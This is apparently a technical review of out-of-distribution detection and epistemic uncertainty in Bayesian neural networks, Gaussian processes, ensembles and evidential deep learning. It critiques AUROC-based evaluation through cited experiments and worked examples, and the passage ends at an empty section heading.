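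### Why wide ReLU networks behave differently

Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a Bayesian neural network with one hidden layer becomes a Gaussian process as the layer's width goes to infinity, if the prior on its weights is suitably scaled. Later work extended this to deeper networks. The Gaussian process's kernel depends on the network's activation function, the nonlinear step each unit applies. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

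The ReLU kernel breaks the link with data density in two ways. First, its prior variance isn't constant. With one hidden layer and the settings D'Angelo and Henning used for points in a plane, the variance is 1.5 at the origin and 26.5 at a distance of 10. Second, they found that the kernel's covariance doesn't track the distance between inputs, so a training point may not be most informative about the inputs nearest to it. The straight line is an extreme case, where the prior covariance between the values at 2.5 and 4 is 10, larger than the variance at 2.5 (6.25).

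To compare the kernels, D'Angelo and Henning drew 20 training points from two clusters in the plane. The RBF kernel gave low uncertainty at the clusters and high uncertainty elsewhere. The uncertainty from an infinitely wide ReLU network didn't follow the clusters, although its predictions at familiar inputs were good. When they arranged the training points in two concentric rings, the ReLU kernel also failed to give high uncertainty in the gap between the rings or in the empty center.

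For networks of finite width, Henning and colleagues approximated the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which draws samples by simulating a particle moving through the space of possible weights. HMC is slow, but its samples approach the true posterior if it runs long enough. With hidden layers of 5 and 100 units, the uncertainty already resembled that of the infinite networks. D'Angelo and Henning got a similar result when they treated the two clusters as a classification problem, where the sampled ReLU networks agreed even in parts of the plane with no data.

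The prior on the weights matters too. In another experiment, D'Angelo and Henning gave the same network two priors, one with a variance that shrinks as the layer gets wider and one without this scaling. Both versions fitted the training data well, but their uncertainties elsewhere differed greatly.

*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves a related result for ReLU classifiers on inputs extremely far from the training data. Before the final step that converts its outputs into probabilities, a ReLU network is linear within each of finitely many regions of its input space. If a single feature keeps growing, the input eventually stays in one region, and under mild conditions the probabilities converge to fixed values. The same happens to every member of an ensemble, so entropy and mutual information level off instead of rising with distance. They could level off at a high value if the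 members become confident of different classes, but nothing ensures this.

### HMC on a full-size image classifier

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran HMC on a much larger scale, sampling the posterior of ResNet-20, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10. This took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training. They compared HMC's AUROC with those of a deep ensemble and two scores designed for detection, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance.

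| Method | CIFAR-100 as OOD | SVHN as OOD |
|---|---|---|
| HMC | 0.857 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.853 | 0.853 |
| ODIN | 0.858 | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.882 | 0.991 |

HMC did slightly better than the ensemble, but the Mahalanobis distance, which requires no posterior, beat both, by a wide margin on SVHN. If AUROC measured the quality of epistemic uncertainty, this result would mean that a distance between image features represents a network's epistemic uncertainty better than a very close approximation to its Bayesian posterior does. However, Izmailov and colleagues scored the HMC samples by the largest class probability, which reflects total uncertainty. Mutual information might have given a different result.

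### High scores on digits and clothes

The Gaussian process experiments on images avoid this complication because they use exact inference and a purely epistemic score. SplitMNIST divides the MNIST handwritten digits into five tasks with two digits each, such as 0 against 1. D'Angelo and Henning trained on 1,000 images per task and coded the two digits as −1 and 1 to treat classification as regression. Their OOD data were either the other eight digits or FashionMNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing.

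| Kernel | Test accuracy | AUROC, other digits | AUROC, clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 99.35% | 0.849 | 0.893 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 99.45% | 0.892 | 0.979 |
| RBF, length scale 10 | 99.42% | 0.884 | 0.990 |
| ReLU, one hidden layer | 98.86% | 0.884 | 0.995 |

The ReLU kernel separated digits from clothing better than any of the RBF kernels, although D'Angelo and Henning had found no theoretical reason to expect it to detect unfamiliar inputs well. When they looked at two-dimensional slices through the space of all possible images, the ReLU kernel's uncertainty wasn't always lowest at the training images, and the images where it was lowest barely looked like digits. One test digit had much higher uncertainty than one picture of clothing.

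A model can therefore have an AUROC of 0.995 and still have low uncertainty on images that are nothing like the training data, as long as the benchmark doesn't include them. Brightness might explain the high score, although D'Angelo and Henning didn't test this. The prior variance of the ReLU kernel grows with the overall size of the pixel values, and a picture of a shirt usually has more bright pixels than a picture of a thin pen stroke. If brightness is the reason, the same model could miss dark unfamiliar images, much as the straight line misses inputs near zero.

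The RBF kernel lost its advantage on images because pixel-by-pixel distance doesn't reliably reflect what images show. Some foreign images are closer to a training digit than some test digits are, so a short length scale gives unusual test digits high uncertainty, while a long one gives some foreign images low uncertainty. D'Angelo and Henning found no length scale that avoids both errors with this training set.

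### When useful knowledge makes detection worse

Correct information in a prior can also make a model worse at out-of-distribution detection. D'Angelo and Henning simulated 35 noisy observations of a sine wave at inputs between 0 and 12.5, almost two full periods. They fitted one Gaussian process with an RBF kernel and another with a periodic kernel, under which every function repeats. On held-out data, the periodic kernel had a mean squared error of 0.014, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. These errors varied widely (standard deviations of 0.008 and 0.016), but the training data were also more probable under the periodic prior.

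The periodic prior helps because an observation in one period is informative about all the others. For the same reason, uncertainty stays low far outside the training range. If the period is known, the posterior variance is the same at any two inputs a whole number of periods apart. An OOD set made by shifting the familiar inputs a hundred periods to the right would therefore give an AUROC of 0.5. The RBF kernel would score close to 1 on the same test.

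Both posteriors are exact. The RBF model is appropriately uncertain about distant inputs, because its prior doesn't imply that the wave continues. The periodic model's confidence there is also justified, since the wave does continue and its predictions are as good as in the training range. Selecting by AUROC would favor the RBF model, even though its prior contains less information about the wave and its test error is larger.

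D'Angelo and Henning connect this with PAC-Bayes theory, which gives upper bounds on a model's expected error. These bounds are tighter when the posterior fits the data and stays close to the prior. This favors a prior concentrated on a few suitable functions, whereas high uncertainty away from the data requires a prior with many functions that differ there.

The evidence for a general trade-off is thin, and they claim only that the two goals can conflict. A prior could in principle be specific where the data lie and vague everywhere else, but people usually state prior knowledge without reference to where the data will be. The digit results give mixed evidence of a trade-off. Of the four kernels in the table, the most accurate was also the best at detecting other digits, while the least accurate was the best at detecting clothing.

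### Priors that restore the link

One response to this problem is to choose a better prior. D'Angelo and Henning themselves show that networks with cosine activations have a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and that in low dimensions their uncertainty is high away from the training data.

Meronen, Trapp and Solin (2021) worked out a more general version in *Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity*. Each hidden unit in their networks computes a wave with a random frequency, and a sum of many such waves doesn't repeat the way functions under the periodic kernel do. The prior covariance depends only on the difference between two inputs, and the uncertainty returns to its prior level away from the data. On regression tasks, these networks predicted about as well as ReLU networks, but approximating their posteriors was harder and required a relatively large number of hidden units.

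A ReLU network can also be repaired after training. In a Bayesian ReLU network with a Gaussian approximation to the posterior, the average output and its standard deviation both grow in proportion to distance from the training data, so their ratio and the network's confidence level off at constants. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) adds a Gaussian process built from infinitely many ReLU units, with a variance that grows as the cube of the distance. The standard deviation then grows faster than the average, and all classes become equally probable far from the data.

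Confidence at extreme distances from the training data had little bearing on some ordinary benchmark results. The added variance lowered the average FPR95 over five OOD sets from 24.8% to 3.9% for networks trained on MNIST, but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for those trained on CIFAR-10. When Kristiadi and colleagues also used synthetic noise images to tune the added variance, the CIFAR-10 figure fell to 24.2%, but calibration on familiar images became slightly worse.

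Other researchers first choose a distribution over functions, then look for a network whose prior matches it. Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025), in *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, do this by training the activation functions, and find that one wide hidden layer can be enough. D'Angelo and Henning object that such methods require someone to specify in advance the region where the prior should hold, which resembles training on OOD examples. *Revisiting the Equivalence of Bayesian Neural Networks and Gaussian Processes* (2024) confirms that a prior trained this way can diverge from its target outside the range of inputs used to train it, though periodic activations reduce the problem.

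In all these cases, the ability to detect unfamiliar inputs comes from the choice of prior. The replies show that Bayesian models can be good detectors, which D'Angelo and Henning don't deny. The replies also support the claim that Bayesian inference doesn't guarantee good detection.

### Who would want such a prior

Uncertainty that rises away from the data can be useful, even if it makes predictions somewhat less accurate. For example, a program that learns by trial and error needs to try unfamiliar situations, but it has no reason to do so if its model is confident about them.

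*Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella et al., 2026) reports this problem with priors based on random ReLU networks. Functions drawn from these priors were nearly straight lines over the plotted range. Fitting such a line at a few clusters of data also fixes its value between them, so uncertainty collapsed in the gaps even though the predictions there were poor. A prior similar to the RBF kernel kept the uncertainty high.

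They then compared the methods on eight standard regression datasets, holding out the middle third of each dataset along one input variable as OOD. For AUROC, they counted only the held-out points that the model predicted badly. They also measured the correlation between uncertainty and the size of the error, using a network trained on the full dataset as a stand-in for the truth.

| Method | AUROC | Correlation with error |
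|---|---|---|
| Ensemble trained on randomly reweighted data | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| ReLU prior | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| RBF-like prior, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |
| RBF-like prior, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |

Correlation with error was lowest for the best detector and highest for the worst. Diaz-Bone and colleagues conclude that a model can recognize unfamiliar regions without ranking errors accurately. They still chose the RBF-like prior for exploration, which is sensible because exploration requires knowing where data are missing.

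Bayesian methods can also do better when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, found that Bayesian scores outperformed their non-Bayesian counterparts on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 5,000 or fewer training images. This is compatible with D'Angelo and Henning's argument, under which a particular posterior can still do well on a particular test.

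Their argument also casts doubt on papers that use OOD detection to compare approximations to the posterior. This comparison makes sense only if the exact posterior is known to be a good detector on that problem. Otherwise, a higher AUROC may be a sign of a worse approximation. In the straight-line example, a faulty method that gave a standard deviation of 1 for all inputs between −1 and 1 would raise the AUROC from 0 to 1.

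### Sampling from where the model is confident

Every unfamiliar input is OOD, so no collection of other datasets can cover them all. Henning and colleagues proposed instead generating inputs for which the model has low uncertainty and checking whether they resemble the training data. One way is to draw inputs with probability proportional to exp(−u/T), where u is the uncertainty and the constant T controls how strongly the sampling favors low values. The generated inputs can then be compared with the training data using a statistical measure of the difference between two samples, rather than by eye.

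For the straight line with T = 1, only about 4% of the generated inputs would fall between 2 and 3, where all the training data lie. The most probable input would be 0, so the check would reveal the model's low uncertainty near 0 even if no one had thought to test there.

With an RBF kernel, uncertainty never exceeds 1, so when sampling with T = 1, an input in empty space is still at least 37% as probable as the most probable input. In a large space, nearly all the samples would come from regions without data. For this kernel, D'Angelo and Henning mention the alternative of sampling in proportion to 1 minus the posterior variance. That quantity falls to zero away from the data.

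In a one-dimensional problem with a cosine-network kernel, D'Angelo and Henning used generated inputs in place of old training data while a model learned a second task. The resulting model looked much like one trained on both tasks at once. On the digit images, neither the RBF nor the ReLU kernel gave uncertainty suitable for generating digits, and they leave open whether any Bayesian neural network could give uncertainty suitable for generating real-world data.

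The periodic model of the sine wave would also fail the check, because it is confident at inputs far outside the training range. The check tests whether uncertainty follows the data distribution more thoroughly than a benchmark does, but a model that correctly encodes how a pattern continues should fail it.

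## Classifier uncertainty as training data grow

An exact posterior can be confident about unfamiliar inputs because of its prior. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) makes a broader argument that applies to any classifier trained only on familiar classes, Bayesian or not. Such a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits an input, but OOD detection requires knowing whether the input came from the training distribution. For example, a model that has learned to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a dog if the airplane has the few features the model uses to distinguish dogs from cats, even though it looks like neither animal.

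Li and colleagues call the first quantity label uncertainty and the second OOD uncertainty. They think the mismatch has no easy fix and that better scores, cleaner datasets and larger models only make it less visible.

### Ambiguous familiar images and confident mistakes

Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, such as a desk with a keyboard and a mug. Li and colleagues used an earlier relabelling of ImageNet to pick out images with more than one valid label. These images come from the training distribution, but the networks were much more uncertain about them than about other ImageNet images. AUROC was only about 0.6 for separating the multi-label images from ImageNet-OOD, the large hand-inspected set of out-of-distribution images.

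This result counts against scores that reflect total uncertainty, such as the largest class probability. It is less of a problem for mutual information, which should stay low when an ensemble's members agree that an image is ambiguous.

The opposite error, confidence about foreign images, is harder to avoid. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks on ImageNet-OOD, Textures and iNaturalist. Using the largest class probability as the score gave an average FPR95 of 66.5%, meaning that about two thirds of the foreign images passed as familiar. Three other scores computed from the class outputs also averaged over 60%.

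Contamination explains some of this, especially on Textures. It also weakens one of the paper's main examples, the "striped" category of Textures. All the scores did about as well as chance there, but some of the images may show zebras. Contamination can't explain the results on ImageNet-OOD, where using the largest class probability as the score gave an FPR95 ranging from 83% for ResNet-18 to 56% for a very large network pretrained on 142 million images.

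Other networks and scores do much better, as Rozumnyi and colleagues showed with EVA02-L. But pretraining can make such results hard to interpret. Li and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the source of ImageNet-OOD's images, had a much higher AUROC on that benchmark, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy.

They also tested text, using a version of the language model BART trained on Multi-NLI. For each pair of sentences in this dataset, the model must decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. FPR95 was 95–96% on SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, and 83–88% on QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia.

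A score that can't separate the two datasets gets an FPR95 of 95%, but for SNLI that may be the right result. SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so a model that has learned to compare sentences can often label SNLI's caption pairs correctly, and high confidence on them is reasonable. The benchmark counts this as a failure because the captions come from another source.

Training on labels may remove information that detection needs. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) reports that pretrained language models detected text from other domains almost perfectly without further training on the in-distribution data. Their FPR95 was 0% in most cases, lower than that of the fine-tuned versions of the same models.

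Distances between a network's internal features have a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training hadn't required it to separate dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and detecting dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of only 0.537. On ImageNet, keeping only the most useful feature directions raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but the best directions for one out-of-distribution dataset worked poorly for others.

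### What happens with unlimited data

Researchers often suggest epistemic uncertainty as the remedy, because it should ignore ambiguity and rise for inputs far from the training data. Li and colleagues respond with a thought experiment in which a model receives unlimited in-distribution data. Its posterior collapses onto a single setting of the parameters, and its epistemic uncertainty vanishes for every input. Since out-of-distribution inputs still exist, epistemic uncertainty must be different from unfamiliarity.

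Whether epistemic uncertainty collapses as training data grow depends on the model. In the straight-line example, data from anywhere except zero eventually determine the slope, and with it the prediction at every input. But a model could instead have a separate unknown label probability for each kind of object, with no shared parameters. A million photographs of cats and dogs would then provide no information about the parameter for airplanes, so the model's epistemic uncertainty about airplanes would stay at its prior level. This is an example of what de Mathelin and colleagues call out-of-distribution uncertainty.

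AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so detection need not get worse as epistemic uncertainty shrinks toward zero everywhere. With a million times as much data, the straight-line model's standard deviation falls from 0.2–0.3 to 0.0002–0.0003 on familiar inputs between 2 and 3, and from 0.4–0.5 to 0.0004–0.0005 on foreign inputs between 4 and 5. AUROC is 1 with either amount of data. It drops to 0.5 only in the limit of infinite data, where every score is zero and every pair ties.

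A computer would reach that point sooner because of rounding error. Programs usually calculate mutual information as the difference between two entropies, and standard 32-bit floating-point numbers hold only about seven significant digits, so very small differences are lost. Higher-precision arithmetic would postpone the problem.

A gradual decline needs another cause. Epistemic uncertainty may shrink faster for foreign inputs than for familiar ones, which changes their order. The score may also include aleatoric uncertainty, which more data do not remove. The invented scores below illustrate this second possibility when epistemic uncertainty falls to a hundredth of its original size.

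| Image | Aleatoric | Epistemic, before | Total, before | Epistemic, after | Total, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| Familiar 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.301 |
| Familiar 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.501 |
| Foreign 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.006 | 0.106 |
| Foreign 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.006 | 0.206 |

The epistemic score separates the two groups perfectly both times. The AUROC of the total score falls from 1 to 0.33 because aleatoric uncertainty now determines the result of nearly all the comparisons.

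### The last-layer experiment

Li and colleagues illustrate their argument with an experiment that fits this second explanation. They trained a single linear layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. They put a prior on the layer's weights and used a Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a normal distribution centered on the most probable weights. They then averaged the predictions over this distribution.

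As the training set grew, the distribution narrowed and detection performance fell toward that of a single classifier with the most probable weights. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that epistemic uncertainty becomes less useful for detection as data accumulate.

The score they plot, however, is the largest class probability of the averaged prediction, which reflects total uncertainty. The comparison with a single classifier only makes sense for this kind of score, because a single classifier makes one prediction per input and so its mutual information is always zero. The experiment therefore shows that averaging over the posterior helps less once the posterior is narrow, but not that mutual information ranks out-of-distribution inputs any worse.

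The thought experiment still supports the narrower conclusion that a fixed cutoff, such as flagging every input with mutual information above 0.1, would eventually flag nothing as training data grow. A model can also learn everything about the labels that its data contain without representing where an input came from. In that case, a low detection score is not evidence that the model's epistemic uncertainty is wrong.

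### The epistemic uncertainty hole

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, measured mutual information directly while varying the amount of training data and the size of the network. They used ensembles of ten small fully connected networks and Monte Carlo dropout on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They expected mutual information to fall with more data, to rise with more parameters (because a larger model can fit the same data in more ways) and to be higher on out-of-distribution images.

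On MNIST, mutual information fell with more data, as expected, but it also fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, mutual information was low for large networks with few training images, where Fellaji and Pennerath expected a peak. They named this region the "epistemic uncertainty hole". The larger networks were somewhat more accurate than the smaller ones, so poor accuracy doesn't explain the hole.

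An ensemble of ten ResNet-18s behaved similarly when trained on fewer than about 1,000 images. In this range, adding images raised its mutual information, which was similar for correct and incorrect predictions.

Large CIFAR-10 networks trained on plenty of data detected SVHN images well, which is hard to reconcile with a general decline as data grow. But AUROC fell below 0.5 in the hole itself and in small networks with many training images. In those small networks, mutual information was low on CIFAR-10 and even lower on SVHN. More data can therefore reverse the order of a purely epistemic score, at least in small networks. Fellaji and Pennerath had no explanation for this, though the straight-line model behaves the same way near zero.

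The expectation that epistemic uncertainty keeps rising with network size is open to question. Under the scaled priors from Neal's work, a Bayesian network approaches a fixed Gaussian process as it gets wider, so its exact epistemic uncertainty should level off. That still gives no reason to expect the uncertainty to collapse.

### More data should reduce uncertainty on average

Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024) proved in a follow-up, *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, that under an exact posterior, mutual information cannot rise on average when new data arrive. The expected fall equals the mutual information between the new label and the test input's label, which is never negative.

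A single observation can raise epistemic uncertainty, even though observations lower it on average. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.9 to the hypothesis that 90% of the pictures from a source show cats and the rest dogs, and probability 0.1 to the hypothesis that only 10% show cats. The mutual information between the hypothesis and the next picture's label is 0.146 nats. Observing a cat lowers this to 0.02, but observing a dog makes the hypotheses equally likely and raises it to 0.37. The model assigns probability 0.82 to a cat, so the average after one picture is 0.083, which is lower than the initial 0.146.

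Fellaji and colleagues tested five methods and found frequent violations. For deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, moving to the next larger training set lowered mutual information in only 42% of cases. They conclude that poor approximations to the posterior must be responsible, because the theorem rules out a fault in the measure. This is plausible, but the theorem averages over labels drawn from the model's own predictive distribution, while the experiments used real labels. If dogs are in fact common in the example above, even an exact posterior will probably become more uncertain at first.

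The proposed remedy is a "conflictual" ensemble with one network for each class. Each network is trained on the equivalent of one imaginary example of its own class for every 20 real examples. This pushes the networks toward different predictions where the real data do not determine the class. The table compares this ensemble with an ordinary deep ensemble, averaged over all the network and training-set sizes.

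| Trained on | Ensemble | Mutual information | Cases where a larger network had more | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Ordinary | 0.014 | 0% | 0.883 |
| MNIST | Conflictual | 0.245 | 96% | 0.862 |
| SVHN | Ordinary | 0.079 | 17% | 0.772 |
| SVHN | Conflictual | 0.427 | 98% | 0.782 |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 0.102 | 15% | 0.691 |
| CIFAR-10 | Conflictual | 0.507 | 100% | 0.742 |

On MNIST, mutual information rose more than seventeenfold and its trend with network size reversed, while AUROC fell by two points. Someone who saw only the AUROCs would conclude that little had changed. For models trained on SVHN, the best detector was dropout combined with label smoothing, which trains networks toward less extreme probabilities. Its AUROC was 0.851, but it never met the expectation about network size and met the expectation about data in only 55% of cases.

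Meeting both expectations doesn't make the conflictual ensemble's uncertainty estimates correct, either. The number of imaginary examples grows in proportion to the number of real ones, so the disagreement among its networks never disappears. For an unambiguous image in a ten-class problem, perfectly trained networks would all give the correct label a probability of about 0.95, except for the network that already favors that label. Mutual information would then stay near 0.10 even with unlimited data, when nothing is left to learn.

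### Better detection with less measured uncertainty

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) confirmed the collapse in wider networks. The experiment used ensembles of ten networks trained on MNIST, with FashionMNIST as the out-of-distribution data and mutual information as the uncertainty score.

| Network width | AUROC | Average mutual information on clothing minus that on digits |
|---|---|---|
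| Base | 0.824 | 0.188 |
| 4 times | 0.840 | 0.169 |
| 8 times | 0.842 | 0.144 |
| 32 times | 0.847 | 0.099 |
| 128 times | 0.848 | 0.100 |

The gap between out-of-distribution and in-distribution images fell by almost half, but AUROC rose slightly. If the mutual information of the wide networks is too low, as Kirsch argues, the detection score improved while the estimates of epistemic uncertainty got worse.

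Kirsch suggests that a single wide network acts like an ensemble. Suppose the predictions of individual networks vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. If we replace each network with the average of 100 networks, the standard deviation between the averages is only 0.02. The individual networks disagree as much as before, but comparing the averages hides that disagreement. Wide layers may average over many internal parts in the same way.

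To test the effect of averaging directly, Kirsch divided 24 networks trained on CIFAR-10 into groups and measured the disagreement between groups. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, mutual information collapsed and AUROC against SVHN slowly fell. Kirsch attributes the lower AUROC to the collapse, but the number of groups also fell from 24 to two, and disagreement measured from two predictions is much noisier than disagreement measured from 24. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) supports this alternative explanation, reporting that detection improves with more posterior samples and that estimates of mutual information from few samples are too low on average.

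Some evidence suggests that wide networks contain hidden ensembles. Kirsch extracted ten smaller networks from a single wide one by switching off different sets of weights, and their mutual information nearly matched that of ten separately trained wide networks. But the procedure chose sets of weights that were as different as possible, so it may have created some of the disagreement that Kirsch measured. Kirsch describes the result as consistent with the explanation, not as proof of it.

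### Choosing between detection and generalization

Li and colleagues recommend first deciding whether a model should detect a change or cope with it. A hospital may want a classifier to work on images from a new scanner, so high uncertainty about all of them would be unhelpful. Training a model to detect changes can make it worse at coping with them. In outlier exposure, researchers train a model to assign equal probability to every class when it is given foreign images. When Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, it became better at detecting most kinds of new classes, but its accuracy on altered images of known classes fell by over 10%.

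Outlier exposure also makes AUROC harder to interpret as a test of epistemic uncertainty, because the model has been trained to give uncertain predictions for particular images, which is different from being uncertain because it lacks knowledge.

The most direct way to detect foreign inputs is to add an extra class for "anything else", but this works only when the class's training examples resemble the foreign inputs that arrive later. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It recognized bottles and cans as foreign but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

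Modelling the distribution of the inputs doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar values are normally distributed with mean 0 and foreign values with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model that matches the familiar distribution exactly and flags improbable values gets an AUROC of 0.86. A model that wrongly centers the familiar values far to the left gets 0.92, the best possible score, because it assigns lower probability to larger values, which are more likely to be foreign. Good detection depends on the ratio of the two densities, and the familiar data can only be used to estimate one of them.

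Li and colleagues therefore call for methods that at least try to estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. They acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally helps. They also advise caution with Bayesian methods and ensembles when in-distribution data are plentiful. This caution is reasonable for scores based on the averaged prediction, but their experiment doesn't show that it also applies to mutual information.

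Some researchers still use the OOD test but draw weaker conclusions from it. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) divides mutual information into contributions from each class and uses the test to compare scores computed from the same posterior. It explicitly does not claim that any of these scores is a reliable detector in general.

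## Evidential networks that rank inputs well but misstate their uncertainty

Evidential deep learning is an alternative to ensembles and Bayesian networks. It takes less compute because it needs only a single pass through one network. For each input, the network outputs a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over label distributions, and researchers read its spread as epistemic uncertainty.

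According to *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen, Ryu et al., 2024), developers of evidential methods claim that the methods need little computation, can distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and perform well on practical tasks, particularly OOD detection. Whether they can distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty is hard to check directly, and good detection scores became a main argument for the approach.

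### Evidence as imaginary counts

A Dirichlet distribution for C classes has one positive parameter per class, α₁ to α_C. The average probability of class k is α_k/S, where S, the total concentration, is the sum of the parameters. The larger S is, the more tightly the distribution clusters around its average.

The parameters behave like counts. Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and both parameters start at 1, which makes every label distribution equally plausible. Bayesian updating adds 1 to a class's parameter each time that label occurs. After three cats and one dog, the parameters are 4 and 2, and the average probability of a cat is 0.67. After 300 cats and 100 dogs, they are 301 and 101, and the average is 0.75 with far less spread.

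An evidential network predicts such counts instead of tallying observations. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (Davies, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) describes the original version, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018. The network outputs a non-negative amount of "evidence" for each class, adds 1 to get the Dirichlet parameters, and reports C/S as its uncertainty, where C is the number of classes and S is the sum of the parameters. With ten classes and no evidence, S is 10 and the uncertainty is 1; with 90 units of evidence, S is 100 and the uncertainty is 0.1. Other versions report the mutual information of the Dirichlet distribution instead.

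It is hard to train a network to output the right amount of evidence. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) that a loss computed from labels cannot in general reward the correct second-order distribution. For example, suppose one bag holds only fair coins and another holds equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. Someone who repeatedly draws a coin, flips it once and discards it will see heads half the time with either bag, so the results contain no information about which bag it was. Evidential methods therefore add a regularization term to the loss, and this term largely determines how much uncertainty the network reports.

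### A target that ignores the amount of data

Shen and colleagues worked out what the common training objectives aim at. One of them, belief matching, has the following loss for an input x with label y, where q is the network's Dirichlet distribution and π is a label distribution drawn from it:

loss = E_q[−ln π_y] + λ KL(q ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)).

The first term rewards q for giving the observed label a high probability. The second penalizes q for differing from the flat distribution, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The weight λ sets the strength of the penalty, and ν = 1/λ.

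To find the best q at x, average the loss over the labels that occur there, with their true probabilities p(k|x). Since the flat distribution has a constant density, the result is

λ E_q[ln q(π) − Σ ν p(k|x) ln π_k] + constant.

A Dirichlet density is proportional to the product of the terms π_k^(α_k − 1). The sum over k is therefore the logarithm of a Dirichlet density with parameters α_k = 1 + νp(k|x), apart from a constant. This turns the whole expression into

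λ KL(q ‖ Dir(1 + νp(·|x))) + constant,

which is smallest when q equals that Dirichlet distribution. Its total concentration is C + ν, because the label probabilities sum to 1. The number of training examples has dropped out.

A Bayesian who starts from the flat distribution and counts n labels at x gets a total of C + n. The table compares the two for ten classes, ν = 100 and identical labels at x.

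| Labels at x | Bayesian total | Bayesian mutual information | Evidential total | Evidential mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.19 | 110 | 0.035 |
| 100 | 110 | 0.035 | 110 | 0.035 |
| 1,000 | 1,010 | 0.0038 | 110 | 0.035 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,010 | 0.0000038 | 110 | 0.035 |

The evidential target is overconfident with ten labels, correct with a hundred and far too uncertain with a million.

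Evidential networks misstate their uncertainty because their loss adds a KL penalty for every example, so the penalty grows as fast as the evidence. Bayesian updating minimizes a similar sum but includes the KL term only once, however many labels there are. The conflictual ensemble has the same problem as the evidential loss, because its imaginary examples grow in number along with the real ones.

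The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty also depends on the regularization weight. An image whose label is never in doubt has no aleatoric uncertainty, yet the ten-class target gives it an expected entropy of 0.43 when ν is 100 and 0.009 when ν is 10,000.

Shen and colleagues proved that several objectives with different motivations share this target. These include belief matching and the objectives of Posterior Networks (PostNet), Natural Posterior Networks (NatPN) and one form of prior network, an evidential model that also trains on foreign images. A version with squared error also has a fixed target, but there is no simple formula for it.

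The result assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum, and it doesn't determine how models trained only on familiar images respond to unfamiliar ones. It also assumes that the penalty applies to all the evidence, but in the original method, as Davies and colleagues describe it, the penalty applies only to evidence for the wrong classes. For an image whose label is never in doubt, that loss doesn't limit the evidence for the correct class, so the problem there is overconfidence.

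Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman raised the issue earlier in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022). They proposed that epistemic uncertainty should fall as data accumulate and vanish in the limit, and argued that evidential losses violate these conditions. Shen and colleagues found that two of the paper's proofs assign an entropy of 0, instead of minus infinity, to a distribution concentrated on a single point. This error invalidates one of the theorems. But the fixed target supports a stronger version of another theorem, in which the uncertainty fails to vanish for every positive λ, not only for large ones.

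### Uncertainty that stays flat while accuracy rises

To check the theory on real data, Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on samples of different sizes and measured their accuracy and average mutual information on held-out images. Accuracy rose with more data, but mutual information stayed almost constant.

They also varied λ from 0.1 down to 0.0001 on CIFAR-10 and measured AUROC against four OOD sets: SVHN, FashionMNIST, Tiny ImageNet and distorted CIFAR-10 images. Smaller values of λ gave better detection. They made 0.0001 the default, which sets ν to 10,000 and the target total to 10,010 for every familiar image. Their training split contained only about 4,000 images of each class, so the setting that did best on the benchmark trains the network to report more evidence for a single image than there were training images in its class.

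A small λ has another benefit, unrelated to OOD detection. With 1,000 classes and ν = 100, the target assigns an average probability of only 101/1,100, or 9%, to a label that is always correct. Raising ν to 10,000 increases this to 91%. One parameter therefore has to control both how sharp the predictions are and how much epistemic uncertainty the network reports.

### Energy-based detection under another name

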